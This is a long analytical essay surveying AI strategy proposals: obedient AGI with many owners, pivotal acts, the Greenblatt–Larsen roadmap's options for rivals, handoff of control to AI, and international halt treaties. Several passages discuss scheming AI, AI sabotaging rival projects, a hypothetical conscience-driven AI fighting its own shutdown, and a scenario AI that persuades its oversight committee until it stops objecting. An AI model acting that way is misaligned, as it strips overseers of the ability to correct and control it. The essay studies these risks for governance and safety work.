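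But the answer makes the argument depend on the first owners holding back, and Herd came to doubt that they would. Two days after posting, he added that the danger seemed so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even at considerable risk. He hoped they would declare a worldwide halt to AGI development, share the benefits of their AI to win over other governments, and use it to enforce the halt with as little force as possible. He also hoped they would then use their obedient AI to help solve value alignment, and launch an independent system with good values before a ruthless person could take control.

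Herd's revised view is therefore more an argument for stopping the spread of AGI early than a prediction of disaster. In a later draft comment for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, posted in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he hoped that the United States would recognise AGI's importance for national security and slow its spread, preferably together with China.

The revision reduces the danger from many owners by accepting more danger from the first owner. One commenter pointed out that people use "pivotal act" both for taking control of the world forever and for preventing rival AGIs for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. Herd wants only the limited kind, but another commenter thought an AI capable of a pivotal act could probably also enforce lasting rule by one country or company. The halt on rival AGIs would stay limited only if the people running it chose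 to limit it.

### When someone would have to act first

Eli Tyre, whom Herd cites as having reached similar conclusions, sets out when waiting would be too dangerous. Tyre's argument in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* mainly concerns hostile superintelligences, but it applies equally to an obedient AI whose owner orders an attack. A pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary if there is a way of fighting that meets both of these conditions:

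- It favours attack over defence, or it favours the more intelligent side over the side with more resources.
- Someone can develop and use it cheaply or secretly.

Tyre explains what it means to favour intelligence by imagining two AIs, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, fighting with fleets of drones. If the less intelligent AI needs only a few extra drones to make up the difference, resources matter more. If it would lose even with a hundred times as many, intelligence matters more, and a large coalition of slightly less intelligent AIs can't rely on its numbers to win.

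Cost and secrecy matter because they determine whether a ban could work. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but making them requires scarce uranium and a complicated process, so the world has kept them to about nine countries. Tyre thinks there would have been very little hope of limiting them if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with electricity, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

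The shared defence that Christiano hopes for could work if no way of fighting met both conditions, the most capable AI was not too far ahead, and the AIs did not collude. Tyre expects both conditions to hold, mainly because an attacker can choose its field. Even if no current weapon met both conditions, each new generation of AI could discover one that did. If each generation had a 20% chance of doing so, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the next ten did.

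A reader objected that attackers in real wars can also choose how to attack, yet Russia failed to overwhelm Ukraine. German submarines had a strong advantage against Allied shipping in the First World War, but even a decisive victory at sea would not have settled the war. Tyre replied that aggressors usually want to conquer a country rather than annihilate it, and that people may forget the most one-sided conflicts because they ended quickly or never started. He was unsure how much weight to give the objection. Past wars are weaker evidence about an AI owner willing to kill almost everyone.

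A government could also influence some of Tyre's conditions. It can make some weapons more expensive to build and harder to hide, though it may have no influence over whether physics favours attackers. The pivotal act that Tyre considers necessary could also come from a coalition of countries rather than a single company.

### What the nuclear precedent supports

Herd finds some hope in nuclear weapons, since deterrence and agreements against their spread have prevented a nuclear war so far. A commenter used the same precedent against his case, saying that nuclear and biological weapons already make attack easier than defence, yet people regard today's world as reasonably safe. A commenter on another copy of the post disputed Herd's worry about a larger number of powers, arguing that deterrence grows with each new one because an aggressor has to fear everyone else.

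The record does suggest that nuclear powers have been more careful than the controllers in the example. If there had been six of them on average over the past 80 years, each with a 0.5% chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would have been about 9%, so either the real risk has been lower or humanity has been lucky.

Avoiding nuclear war has certainly taken some luck. Herd mentions two occasions when someone refused to fire nuclear weapons even though protocol required it. He doesn't want the future to depend on more people disobeying orders out of conscience.

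More armed powers strengthen deterrence only if they can still strike back after an attack. Herd thinks AGI might let one side win without suffering retaliation and could spread much more widely than nuclear weapons have. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, similarly argues that AGI exceeds nuclear precedents and that conventional military strategy cannot contain it. These are forecasts about weapons that don't exist yet. If victims of an AGI attack could reliably retaliate, the nuclear record would be more reassuring.

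But even then, obedient AI would remove a safeguard. A leader who wants to launch nuclear missiles needs other people to carry out the order, and they might not do it, just as the two people in Herd's examples didn't. A leader whose AI controls the weapons may not need anyone's help.

### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Technical work that makes AI obedient may therefore make the AI's owners more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan through a system that won't reliably follow it. Training a model on human feedback makes it more helpful to everyone, including people planning an attack. Developers also use this training to make models refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them.

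How much a technique adds to the danger depends on who can use it. Customers can try to trick a model with carefully worded requests. Its designers, and anyone who steals its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), can change its goals directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that they examined only a few techniques and that their conclusion about future AGI is necessarily speculative.

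They reject the stronger claim, which they attribute to the philosopher Simon Friederich, that aligned AGI is open to misuse by definition because it does whatever its operators want. It matters whose goals the AI serves. If it served everyone whose interests count morally, no group could use it against the rest. Misuse is also harder if an AI is aligned only with the goals its owner had at a particular time, because an owner who later becomes ruthless can't simply redirect it. But the owner can't easily correct a mistake either, and the system may become misaligned as people's goals change.

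Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest several kinds of research that could reduce the risk of an AI takeover without making misuse more likely:

- Developers could build AI that relies on learned habits instead of making long-term plans.
- They could give AI goals with clear limits in time and scope.
- They could make its behaviour more robust, so that misleading inputs can't push it off course.
- They could improve AI control, which aims to keep people safe even if the AI is trying to subvert its safeguards.

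None of these gives an owner precise control over what the AI wants, which makes them less useful to an attacker but also less attractive to the power-seeking owners Herd expects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find social measures more promising, because slowing a race or requiring independent risk assessments should reduce both misalignment and misuse.

They don't conclude that researchers should stop working on alignment, since the technique could still prevent more harm than it causes. In the earlier example with five developers, universal adoption cut the total risk from 67% to 5%, so misuse would have to add a new risk of about 66% to cancel the benefit. If five controllers each had a 0.5% chance per year of ordering an attack, it would take more than 40 years to add that much risk. With these numbers, alignment is clearly worth having, but it leaves people with a limited time to deal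 with the controllers.

### AI that refuses to attack

An AI could also take the place of the person who refuses to fire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a superhuman AI that consistently aimed to resist misuse would usually succeed. One commenter on Herd's post argued that an AI that truly followed instructions could simply be told to do the right thing, and that researchers should prioritize AI that does so.

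Herd agreed that they should work on this but saw several difficulties. Someone has to decide who the result should be right for. An early AGI might be only slightly more capable than people and have little idea what its rivals were planning, so it couldn't be sure whether a risky act was justified. And every technique he could think of for giving an AI good values would work equally well for making it obey one person.

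Owners may also remove the refusal. Another commenter pointed out that anyone with an openly available model can already turn it from having good values to simply obeying, with little loss of ability. Someone suggested building a conscience into the hardware, perhaps with chips that destroy themselves if tampered with. A sceptic replied that an owner with full control of a machine could replace its parts. He thought the only reliable protection was to keep the model and the hardware away from untrustworthy users and let them use the AI over a network. This could restrain a company's customers, but the company would still have full control.

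Refusal also conflicts with corrigibility, a common safety goal that an AI should let people correct it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that whoever can correct an AI's goals can also give it worse ones. An AI that resisted every change to its values would be harder for a ruthless owner to misuse, but nobody could fix it if its developers had given it the wrong values.

Refusal is therefore most useful if nearly every controller leaves it in place. In the example with thirty controllers, suppose that 27 have AI that always refuses to attack and three have AI that always obeys. The chance of an attack within 20 years falls from 95% to 26%, the same as with only three controllers. If all thirty have AI that refuses nine out of ten attack orders, the chance is also 26%, provided that no controller tries again or retrains the system after a refusal.

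An AI with a conscience could go further and stop other owners from attacking, but this raises the problem of legitimacy again. A commenter imagined such an AI sabotaging dangerous projects while most people didn't believe they were dangerous. The public would try to shut it down, and it might fight back because it expected humanity to die out if it lost. It could become "the most hated thing on the planet" even if it was right. The commenter preferred to build public support for regulation first.

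A commenter on the other copy of Herd's post proposed a way to win that support. The owner of an obedient AI would tell it to align itself with the goals of all humanity, then invite other owners to join an alliance around it. The commenter hoped that more owners would join than act alone, which is more likely if a lone project can't keep up with a well-funded alliance. If thirty owners formed three alliances, each no more likely to attack than a single owner, the 20-year risk in the example would again fall from 95% to 26%. But members would have to give up separate control of their AI, and the owners with the most to gain from attacking would be the least willing to do that.

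## The AI 2040 roadmap's four ways to deal with competitors

An alliance of owners can't restrain a developer who refuses to join, so a careful company also needs a plan for such rivals. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, list four options in a 2026 alignment roadmap. The company could give competitors its alignment method, outrace them, stop them through regulation, or stop them through sabotage. The roadmap supplements *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a scenario that calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Greenblatt and Larsen describe the supplement as a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to a finished product.

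### A careful company with a short lead

Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is between one and twelve months ahead of its competitors. They also assume that the company's leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but lean towards carrying on and would accept a large risk to improve their chances of winning. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than this. Even for a company that follows their advice, they think a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely result, because the company would have so little time.

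They call this situation Plan C. The label comes from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which ranks situations by how much political will there is to deal with the danger.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What they have for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2–9 months |
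| D | A small team inside an AI company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can test them in advance. If they are roughly right, the amount of political will could change the risk about tenfold. The estimates cover only takeovers by AI, so an owner who orders an obedient AI to attack, as Herd fears, would be an additional danger under every plan.

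Despite these estimates, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into improving Plans C and D. This makes sense if Plan A is unlikely whatever safety researchers do. Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance that the world ends up in Plan C. Research that cuts the risk there by five percentage points lowers the overall risk by 1.5 points. A campaign that makes Plan A one percentage point more likely, and Plan E one point less likely, lowers it by only about 0.7 points. But if the campaign could make Plan A three points more likely, it would lower the overall risk by more than the research would.

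### From preparation to handoff

The company begins with a period of preparation, while its AI systems are too weak to pose a major existential danger or to transform safety research. Mitigation starts once AI speeds up the labour in AI research about threefold. From then on the company has to guard against scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate, and it tries to get as much safety research as it can from systems it doesn't fully trust. When its AI becomes capable enough to automate both AI development and safety research, the company stops making it more capable and spends most of its lead making it trustworthy. After this pause comes the handoff. The AI systems take over nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions, which is how Greenblatt defines deferring to AI in *How do we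 (more) safely defer to AIs?*

A company that pauses for a few months could do a lot of safety research, but a rival can do even more capability research in the same time. One estimate in the roadmap assumes that the speed-up of safety research equals the speed-up of AI research raised to the power of 0.6, so when AI makes ordinary AI research 15 times faster, safety research is only about five times faster. A four-month pause would give the company 20 months' worth of safety research, while a rival with similar AI could do five years' worth of capability research.

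Such pressure is the main reason for letting AI systems manage the situation. One reader of the roadmap imagines a rival three months away from explosive self-improvement and a response that would take people 25 to 125 years to work out. To finish in time, AI systems would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. The reader doubts that they could go more than about ten times as fast if people had to check everything, so people would have to stop checking. The reader also sees a reason to wait, because handing control to a scheming AI early gives up every other way the danger might have passed, such as the government intervening or the rival failing by itself.

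### Who would choose among the four

Greenblatt and Larsen say that after the handoff, people at the company no longer need an overall strategy. The AI systems would decide how to deal with competitors. They would have to stay ahead while making each new generation at least as trustworthy as the last, or find a way to hold competitors back.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, distinguishes two steps in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). People hand off trust when they let AI systems become powerful enough to betray them successfully. They hand off decisions when AI systems make the important choices in practice, even if a person still formally approves them. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king whose word is law but whose grand vizier decides in practice whether the kingdom invades its neighbour.

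*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends that the AI systems remain corrigible to some group of people. A board might therefore be able to veto an act of sabotage. But if the board has approved every proposal for months and no longer understands the details, it probably won't use the veto.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree about when to take this risk. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Greenblatt wrote that giving up control could be the right choice even if there is a serious chance that the AI is scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. He also thought that good judgement might be harder to achieve than honesty. For a full handoff of decisions to go well, the AI must be competent at tasks whose results people can hardly check, such as choosing how to treat a rival, and it must really be trying to do them. Kokotajlo accepted that the alternatives could be worse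 but urged Greenblatt not to normalize handing power to untrustworthy AI.

### Giving competitors the alignment method

The least hostile option is to develop an alignment method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable, and give it to everyone. If the method takes few enough resources to use, Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors to use it, and the world ends up with many aligned AIs. If it still takes a lot of resources, competitors who are racing hard will turn it down, and their AI will very probably go rogue.

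The alignment tax decides whether a competitor adopts the method, because the competitor weighs the tax against its own benefit, and most of the benefit goes to other people. In an invented example, the method cuts a rival's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 1%. The rival would lose 100 in a catastrophe, so the method is worth 9 to it, but it refuses because it expects to lose 15 by falling behind in the race. Everyone else would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, so the rival's adoption would be worth 90 to them.

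| | The rival | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gain from cutting the risk by 9 points | 9 | 90 |
| Cost of the delay | 15 | 0 |
| Overall effect of adoption | −6 | +90 |

The rival will use the method voluntarily only if it costs less than 9, but for the world as a whole it is worth using at any cost below 99. If the cost is between those figures, offering the method for free won't persuade the rival to use it. Explaining it again won't help either, because the rival already understands the method and believes it works.

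Several things could change the rival's decision. More research might reduce the cost from 15 to 8. Other people could pay the rival more than 6 to adopt the method, and would still benefit if they paid 80. If the rival learned from new evidence that its real risk was 20%, cutting it to 1% would be worth 19, and it would adopt the method without payment. But a rival that puts its risk at only 3%, falling to 0.3% with the method, gains just 2.7 and will refuse even a modest tax.

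How much a competitor loses from the delay also depends on what the others do, because falling behind is relative. If all of them accepted the same delay, each might lose 3 instead of 15 and prefer to adopt. A gift from the leader isn't enough to bring this about, since each competitor must first believe that the others will accept the delay too.

Opinions differ on how large the tax will be. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* argues that some approaches for AI systems based on language models would have a low tax, but warns that having good plans could give people an excuse to go ahead at full speed. *Alignment is not all you need* focuses more on the race itself, because the rush to be first could keep developers from implementing a solution properly even if they have one. Both could be right, since a method that needs only 5% more computing power still has a high tax if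 the developer must also spend three months confirming that it worked.

The leader may also hesitate to share everything because alignment work can improve capabilities. For example, Greenblatt and Larsen want AI systems to become much better at conceptual reasoning so that the systems can do good safety research on questions with no easy test. They acknowledge that this could bring more powerful AI sooner.

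If competitors adopt the method and apply it correctly, the risk from misaligned AI falls sharply. But the world then has many owners with obedient AI, the situation Herd warns about. Giving the method away leads to a much better outcome if the AI systems are also good at refusing orders to attack, or if only a few competitors are capable enough to need the method.

### Outracing every competitor

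When the tax is too high for competitors to accept, the leader could try to get so far ahead that those competitors no longer matter. Greenblatt and Larsen imagine the leader's AI systems first improving their own software very quickly and then developing powerful physical technology, such as nanotechnology. The leader would need some of its lead left after the pause to do this, so they advise against using it all up.

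But the leader has to pay the alignment tax too. Suppose a careless rival is three months behind and doubles the capability of its AI every two months. If safety work stretches the leader's doubling time to three months, the rival catches up after nine months. If it stretches it to only 2.2 months, the rival needs 33 months. In general, the time until the rival catches up is

lead × leader's doubling time ÷ (leader's doubling time − rival's doubling time).

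The leader's AI becomes only eight times as capable in nine months, but more than 30,000 times as capable in 33 months. The leader therefore probably has time to develop something decisive with the lower tax, but may not with the higher one. The calculation assumes that growth continues smoothly and that nobody steals the leader's work. A theft of its trained models could erase the lead immediately and give the models to someone less careful.

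Speed also creates a danger inside the company. The AI systems must align each new generation, and fast progress means many generations in a short time. If each generation had a 98% chance of being as trustworthy as the last, there would be a 67% chance that all of the first 20 were. The odds would be better if the systems could notice and correct their mistakes. Greenblatt hopes they can, provided the first systems are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. He calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference", and no one knows how aligned and wise the first systems would have to be to meet it.

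A rival that falls behind can still build a dangerous AI later. Outracing it only gives the leader a better chance to defend everyone, as Christiano hopes, or to stop the rival from continuing.

Some critics think the company should not pause at all. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker objects to the pause in *AI 2040* because it lets other companies catch up, and says that anyone who worries about companies taking risks to beat their rivals should prefer a monopoly. He also doubts that researchers can discover anything deep about alignment without contact with the systems they are trying to align. This objection largely doesn't apply to the roadmap, because the company pauses when it already has very capable systems to study. His point about catching up is stronger. But a monopoly removes only the risks that come from competition, and if the monopolist's own AI were misaligned, no one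 would be in a position to stop it.

### Stopping competitors by regulation

Regulation could work in two ways. The leading company could persuade the government to bar everyone else from building advanced AI, which Greenblatt and Larsen call regulatory capture. Or it could push for rules that require every developer to use the alignment method despite the cost, so that nobody gains by leaving it out.

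A requirement that covers everyone addresses the rival's refusal in the example. The rival loses 6 by adopting, so an expected penalty above 6 is enough to make it adopt. If inspectors catch only 30% of violations, the penalty has to be above 20. When the rule also slows the rival's competitors and cuts its loss from 15 to 3, the rival gains by complying and only needs to be confident that the others are complying too. Regulation can therefore work with a much higher alignment tax than voluntary adoption can.

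Barring all competitors is simpler to enforce, since an inspector only has to find out whether a project exists, not whether it has applied a difficult method correctly. But it leaves one company with enormous power and no competitor to expose its mistakes. The government would also find it hard to judge the company's motives, because a company that sincerely believed only its own AI was safe would ask for the same law as one that wanted a monopoly for profit.

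Both versions require a government that can act in time and reach every dangerous project. If the company has spent ten months of a twelve-month lead on the pause, the legislature has two months to pass a law and set up an inspectorate. A national law also doesn't bind a foreign competitor, which may be the one catching up. The government would then need some form of international agreement or strict controls on the chips and trained models that foreign projects depend on.

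Greenblatt and Larsen therefore want the company to begin long before the handoff. Throughout the roadmap they give high priority to "buying time", which includes using AI labour to make governments more willing and able to slow AI development. The company's AI systems would demonstrate dangers, look for secret projects, and improve the chip monitoring that Carlsmith also hopes for. An AI could, for example, watch a data centre and report only whether the owner is complying. Much of this work is easier to check than alignment research, because one team can try to defeat a system another team designed.

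Better tools won't help if officials aren't willing to use them. Greenblatt and Larsen think it very plausible that a government would fail to organise a slowdown even after seeing good evidence that AI systems were scheming, because it was unconvinced or incompetent. They want companies to prepare for a period of repeatedly catching their AI misbehaving and having to keep using it. Regulation is therefore a doubtful fallback for a company that has left it until last, though it could still be the best option for one that has spent years preparing governments to act.

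### Stopping competitors by sabotage

In the most drastic ending, the leader stops its rivals by force or covert interference. Greenblatt and Larsen include options ranging from disrupting rival projects to taking over the world. They list these as possible outcomes and don't suggest that a company would have any right to pursue them.

Unlike the other endings, sabotage doesn't depend on the rival's consent, a cheap method or a cooperative government, so someone might consider it after everything else had failed. It is a pivotal act in MIRI's sense and shares most of the difficulties of other pivotal acts. For example, it has to stop new projects as well as current ones. If a new project appeared each year and the leader had a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all of them for ten years would be about 35%.

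Critch's objection to planning a pivotal act applies fully here, as does Herd's warning that attempting one could start a war. A government that learned of such a plan would also have good reason to seize the company.

After the handoff, the AI that carries out the sabotage may not be trustworthy. To succeed, it needs to be very good at defeating other people's defences and free to act without close supervision. A scheming AI could use that skill and freedom against the company itself. Greenblatt and Larsen recognise this danger when they discuss using AI for weapons research, and warn that AI systems might take control of the weapons. The company would be relying on its alignment method most heavily where a mistake would do the most harm.

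Sabotage also conflicts with building an AI that people would want to trust. An AI that refuses to help anyone seize power would refuse its own company too. If the developers trained it to make an exception when it judged the danger great enough, outsiders would have to trust its judgement and whoever wrote the exception. A rival government that learned of the exception would probably consider the AI a weapon, however good its values were.

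### A treaty with a misaligned rival

The AI systems might also make a deal with a competitor who has not solved alignment. Greenblatt and Larsen mention a deal as one way to stall competitors, and the team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), describes one. In the scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese company, DeepCent. In the "slowdown" ending, one of two, OpenBrain pulls back in time to build a safer line of systems, while DeepCent's AI stays misaligned.

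By July 2028 an army of superintelligences called Safer-4 works for the United States. Kokotajlo explains that they follow a written specification telling them to obey an oversight committee. Safer-4 negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts it into effect. The committee's members raise no objections, because Safer-4 patiently persuaded them that they were wrong whenever they objected in the past, and they have stopped objecting. The committee handed off trust to Safer-4 long before this, and by now it has handed off decisions too.

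Here the aligned side makes a deal with its competitor. It does not share its alignment method, remove the competitor or make the competitor's AI safe. A misaligned AI may accept such a deal out of self-interest. For example, if it has a 10% chance of winning an all-out conflict that would destroy a fifth of everything the two sides want, fighting is worth 8% of the total to the misaligned AI and 72% to the aligned side. Both sides would do better with any settlement that gives the misaligned AI more than 8% and less than 28%.

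The calculation assumes that both sides can rely on the settlement, which is difficult to ensure. Kokotajlo suggests that countries might want AI systems to enforce agreements, since people break their word and suitably trained AI might not. But a misaligned AI has not been suitably trained, so it will keep the agreement only as long as it expects to lose by breaking it. The aligned side must therefore monitor it closely and stay strong enough to punish a violation.

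*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) is more optimistic about what AI negotiators could do. It argues that AI progress might slow down within a few weeks of a handoff, because aligned AI systems would be alarmed by its speed and better than people at arranging a joint slowdown. They might also find it easier to trust each other, for example by inspecting each other's source code. A commenter pointed out that inspecting source code fits an older picture of AI. Developers train today's systems instead of writing them line by line, and a system can no more interpret its own weights than a person can interpret their own neurons. Unless interpretability research improves a great deal, an AI that inspected a rival might learn little about its intentions.

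In the treaty negotiations, an AI that doesn't share the interests of the rival country's people negotiates on their behalf, and their government may not realise it. On the American side, the committee formally keeps control but has little influence on the terms. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The treaty can prevent a catastrophe and still leave very few people in control of the future.

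### Stopping and exporting the method

A company that dislikes all of these options could give up its lead, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self-immolation". The company stops making its AI more capable, lets competitors overtake it, and puts all its resources into safety research and preparing for a handoff of control to AI. It then passes the results to whichever company ends up making that handoff. Governments and competitors would also see that the company took the danger seriously enough to give up its lead.

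Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, gave this option a larger role in a 2025 plan for a responsible developer. The developer aims for one of three outcomes. The first is that its AI systems become able to manage further scaling safely without human researchers, which is close to a successful handoff. The second is that developers agree to a long, coordinated pause. If neither is possible, the developer destroys its own lead. Greenblatt and Larsen treat this last step as an unlikely alternative to their main plan, mostly because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. But they find it quite plausible that it will seem obviously right in hindsight, and they compare it to refusing to take part in an atrocity that will happen anyway.

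In the earlier example with five developers, the total risk falls from 67% to about 59% whether the leader applies the method or stops. The case for staying in the race therefore depends on what the leader can do about the other four.

Whether the leader should stop also depends on how safe it is. Suppose a short lead keeps its own risk at 20%, but it has a 25% chance of eliminating the danger from all four rivals through one of the roadmap's endings. If it stays in the race, the total risk is about 55%. If it stops and no one uses its exported method, the risk is 59%, so staying is slightly better. If just one rival applies the method properly and cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 49%, and if two do, it falls to 37%. With these numbers, the leader should stop if it can count on at least one rival to use its method well.

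Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that exporting techniques would work, because competitors might well fail to implement them. The careful company would then have handed the most important decisions to people less able to make them. They add that a company should be suspicious of this argument, because it is convenient for anyone who wants to stay ahead. Most leading companies will believe that their rivals are too careless to be trusted with the lead.

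Their doubt is reasonable for methods that rely on skilled judgement. A company can publish code and training data, but not its staff's experience of what a misleading test result looks like. A competitor might follow the instructions, pass the recommended tests, and then go faster because it believes it is safe. The careful company could reduce this problem by sending engineers to help and offering to review the results, if the competitor agreed.

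The competitor also needs someone who wants the method. According to *Ten people on the inside*, if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, some will very probably be careless about misalignment, but ten thoughtful employees with a small budget could still substantially reduce the risk at such a company. During the dangerous period, many more concerned people will be outside the company than inside it, so the post advises outsiders to plan research that they can export to the few inside. This is Greenblatt's Plan D from the outsiders' point of view. The ten employees couldn't use a method that delays the whole company by three months, because they can't order a delay, but they might use a monitoring tool that they can install in an afternoon.

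Stopping can also make sense because of what a company learns about its own AI. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* describes a careful company with a 10% chance of building an aligned AI and a less careful one with a 4% chance. When the careful company tests its system, more than half the time the results lower its estimate below 4%, and it would rather let the other company go first. For example, a test that passes every aligned system and catches 70% of misaligned ones would fail the careful company's AI 63% of the time. The company would then know that its AI was misaligned.

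The post concludes that agreements to deploy whichever AI is most aligned could be very valuable. This is attractive because a company whose AI tested badly wouldn't have to choose between releasing a dangerous system and hoping that its rival's was better. But with odds as low as 10% and 4%, neither firm should release anything if they can both wait. They would also need to sign the agreement before either saw its results, since a firm that knows it did well has less reason to sign.

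A company that gives up its lead still has the trained model that produced it and must protect that model from theft, possibly with less money, because customers will move to newer systems. Investors or a government might also replace the leaders who decided to stop, and then restart the work. A company that intends to stop in an emergency would therefore have to settle in advance who could overrule the decision, who would guard the model, and which competitors would receive its research.

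## Proposals to reach an international agreement first

A company can't make its rivals slow down by giving up its lead, but governments might be able to. Two groups want governments to agree on limits before anyone has solved alignment, so that developers don't have to choose between finishing alignment research and keeping up with competitors. MIRI's technical governance team proposes halting the development of more capable AI, potentially for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the course it recommends in its AI 2040 scenario, would let development continue slowly and in public. Both plans need the United States and China to lead them, and both groups admit that the political will is missing.

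### A halt that could last decades

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote MIRI's proposal out as a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a halt has to cover every country. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

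The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Operations used to train a new model | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Nobody may train it |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Less than 10^22 | Nothing |

People could keep using the AI that already exists. Developers could also keep training existing models, but only up to 10^23 further operations. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

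Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories make. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records and electricity use. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a monitored facility.

At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so anyone cheating with one small cluster would pose little threat at first. But better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the same 16 chips could do the equivalent of the two-year run in three days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce.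 They dislike restricting research but think it is necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, and governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

The case for tracking chips is much stronger than the case that a research ban would hold. Chips are bulky and come from known factories, whereas a researcher can carry a new algorithm in their head.

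### MIRI's answer to automated alignment research

If AI could solve alignment quickly, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues respond that automating alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan, which none has published, and acted far more cautiously than they do today. But they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble", for two main reasons.

Early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them adds to the danger that the research is supposed to remove. The early AGIs must also be either aligned already, so that they try to help, or misaligned but controllable enough to do useful work. Scher and colleagues consider each possibility unlikely on its face, and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

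Chen and colleagues' experiment, published nine months later, weakens the second reason a little, because the AI systems did useful research even though they sometimes cheated. The first reason stands, because the experiment gives no evidence about whether such systems could align a superintelligence. The two reasons show that a government shouldn't plan on automated research succeeding, though it might, and that is enough to support the argument for a long halt. If the research goes well, leaders can end a long halt early, but a government that has prepared for only a six-month halt may be unable to extend it.

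The halt would also limit how far alignment research could be automated. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Alignment researchers would have to use existing models, but they could still run many small experiments. A half-hour training run on one chip, like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, uses thousands of times less computation than the level at which monitoring begins. The research ban could be a bigger obstacle, since new training methods often improve alignment and capability together. The draft treaty lets its technical body exempt activities it considers safe, and gives safety evaluations as an example.

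Scher and colleagues add that the world would need a halt even if someone solved alignment quickly, because leaders would want years, at least, to deal with the concentration of power, human misuse of AI, mass unemployment and other problems. Their point about power is persuasive. They estimate that an aligned superintelligence built under present conditions would answer to between one and ten people, and, as Herd argues, reliable obedience makes that more dangerous. Unemployment is a weaker reason to stop, because governments can respond to it while AI advances.

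Adding these problems to the list also means that a halt might never end, because governments will never finish preventing misuse or the abuse of power, even though researchers could in principle finish solving alignment. Scher and colleagues offer no evidence that governments would use the time well.

### Plan A's slower race

In the Plan A scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) describes how they do it. He helped write the scenario but speaks only for himself. Plan A has the same name as the best case in Greenblatt's ranking, and both give researchers about ten years.

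1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They find the existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work.
4. Companies train new models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same pace.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.
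6. When they are very confident in the result, they let AI go further.

In the scenario, the whole world stops training new models for about six months before the permanent rules are ready. The AI Futures Project stresses that the scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that the team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and that even if it does happen, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

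Plan A allows several companies in several countries to reach the frontier, so that no one company or government controls all the best AI. Herd would worry about so many owners. But the trained models stay inside guarded data centres, and foreign auditors watch the places where companies develop new ones, so an owner would have much less freedom to prepare an attack in secret.

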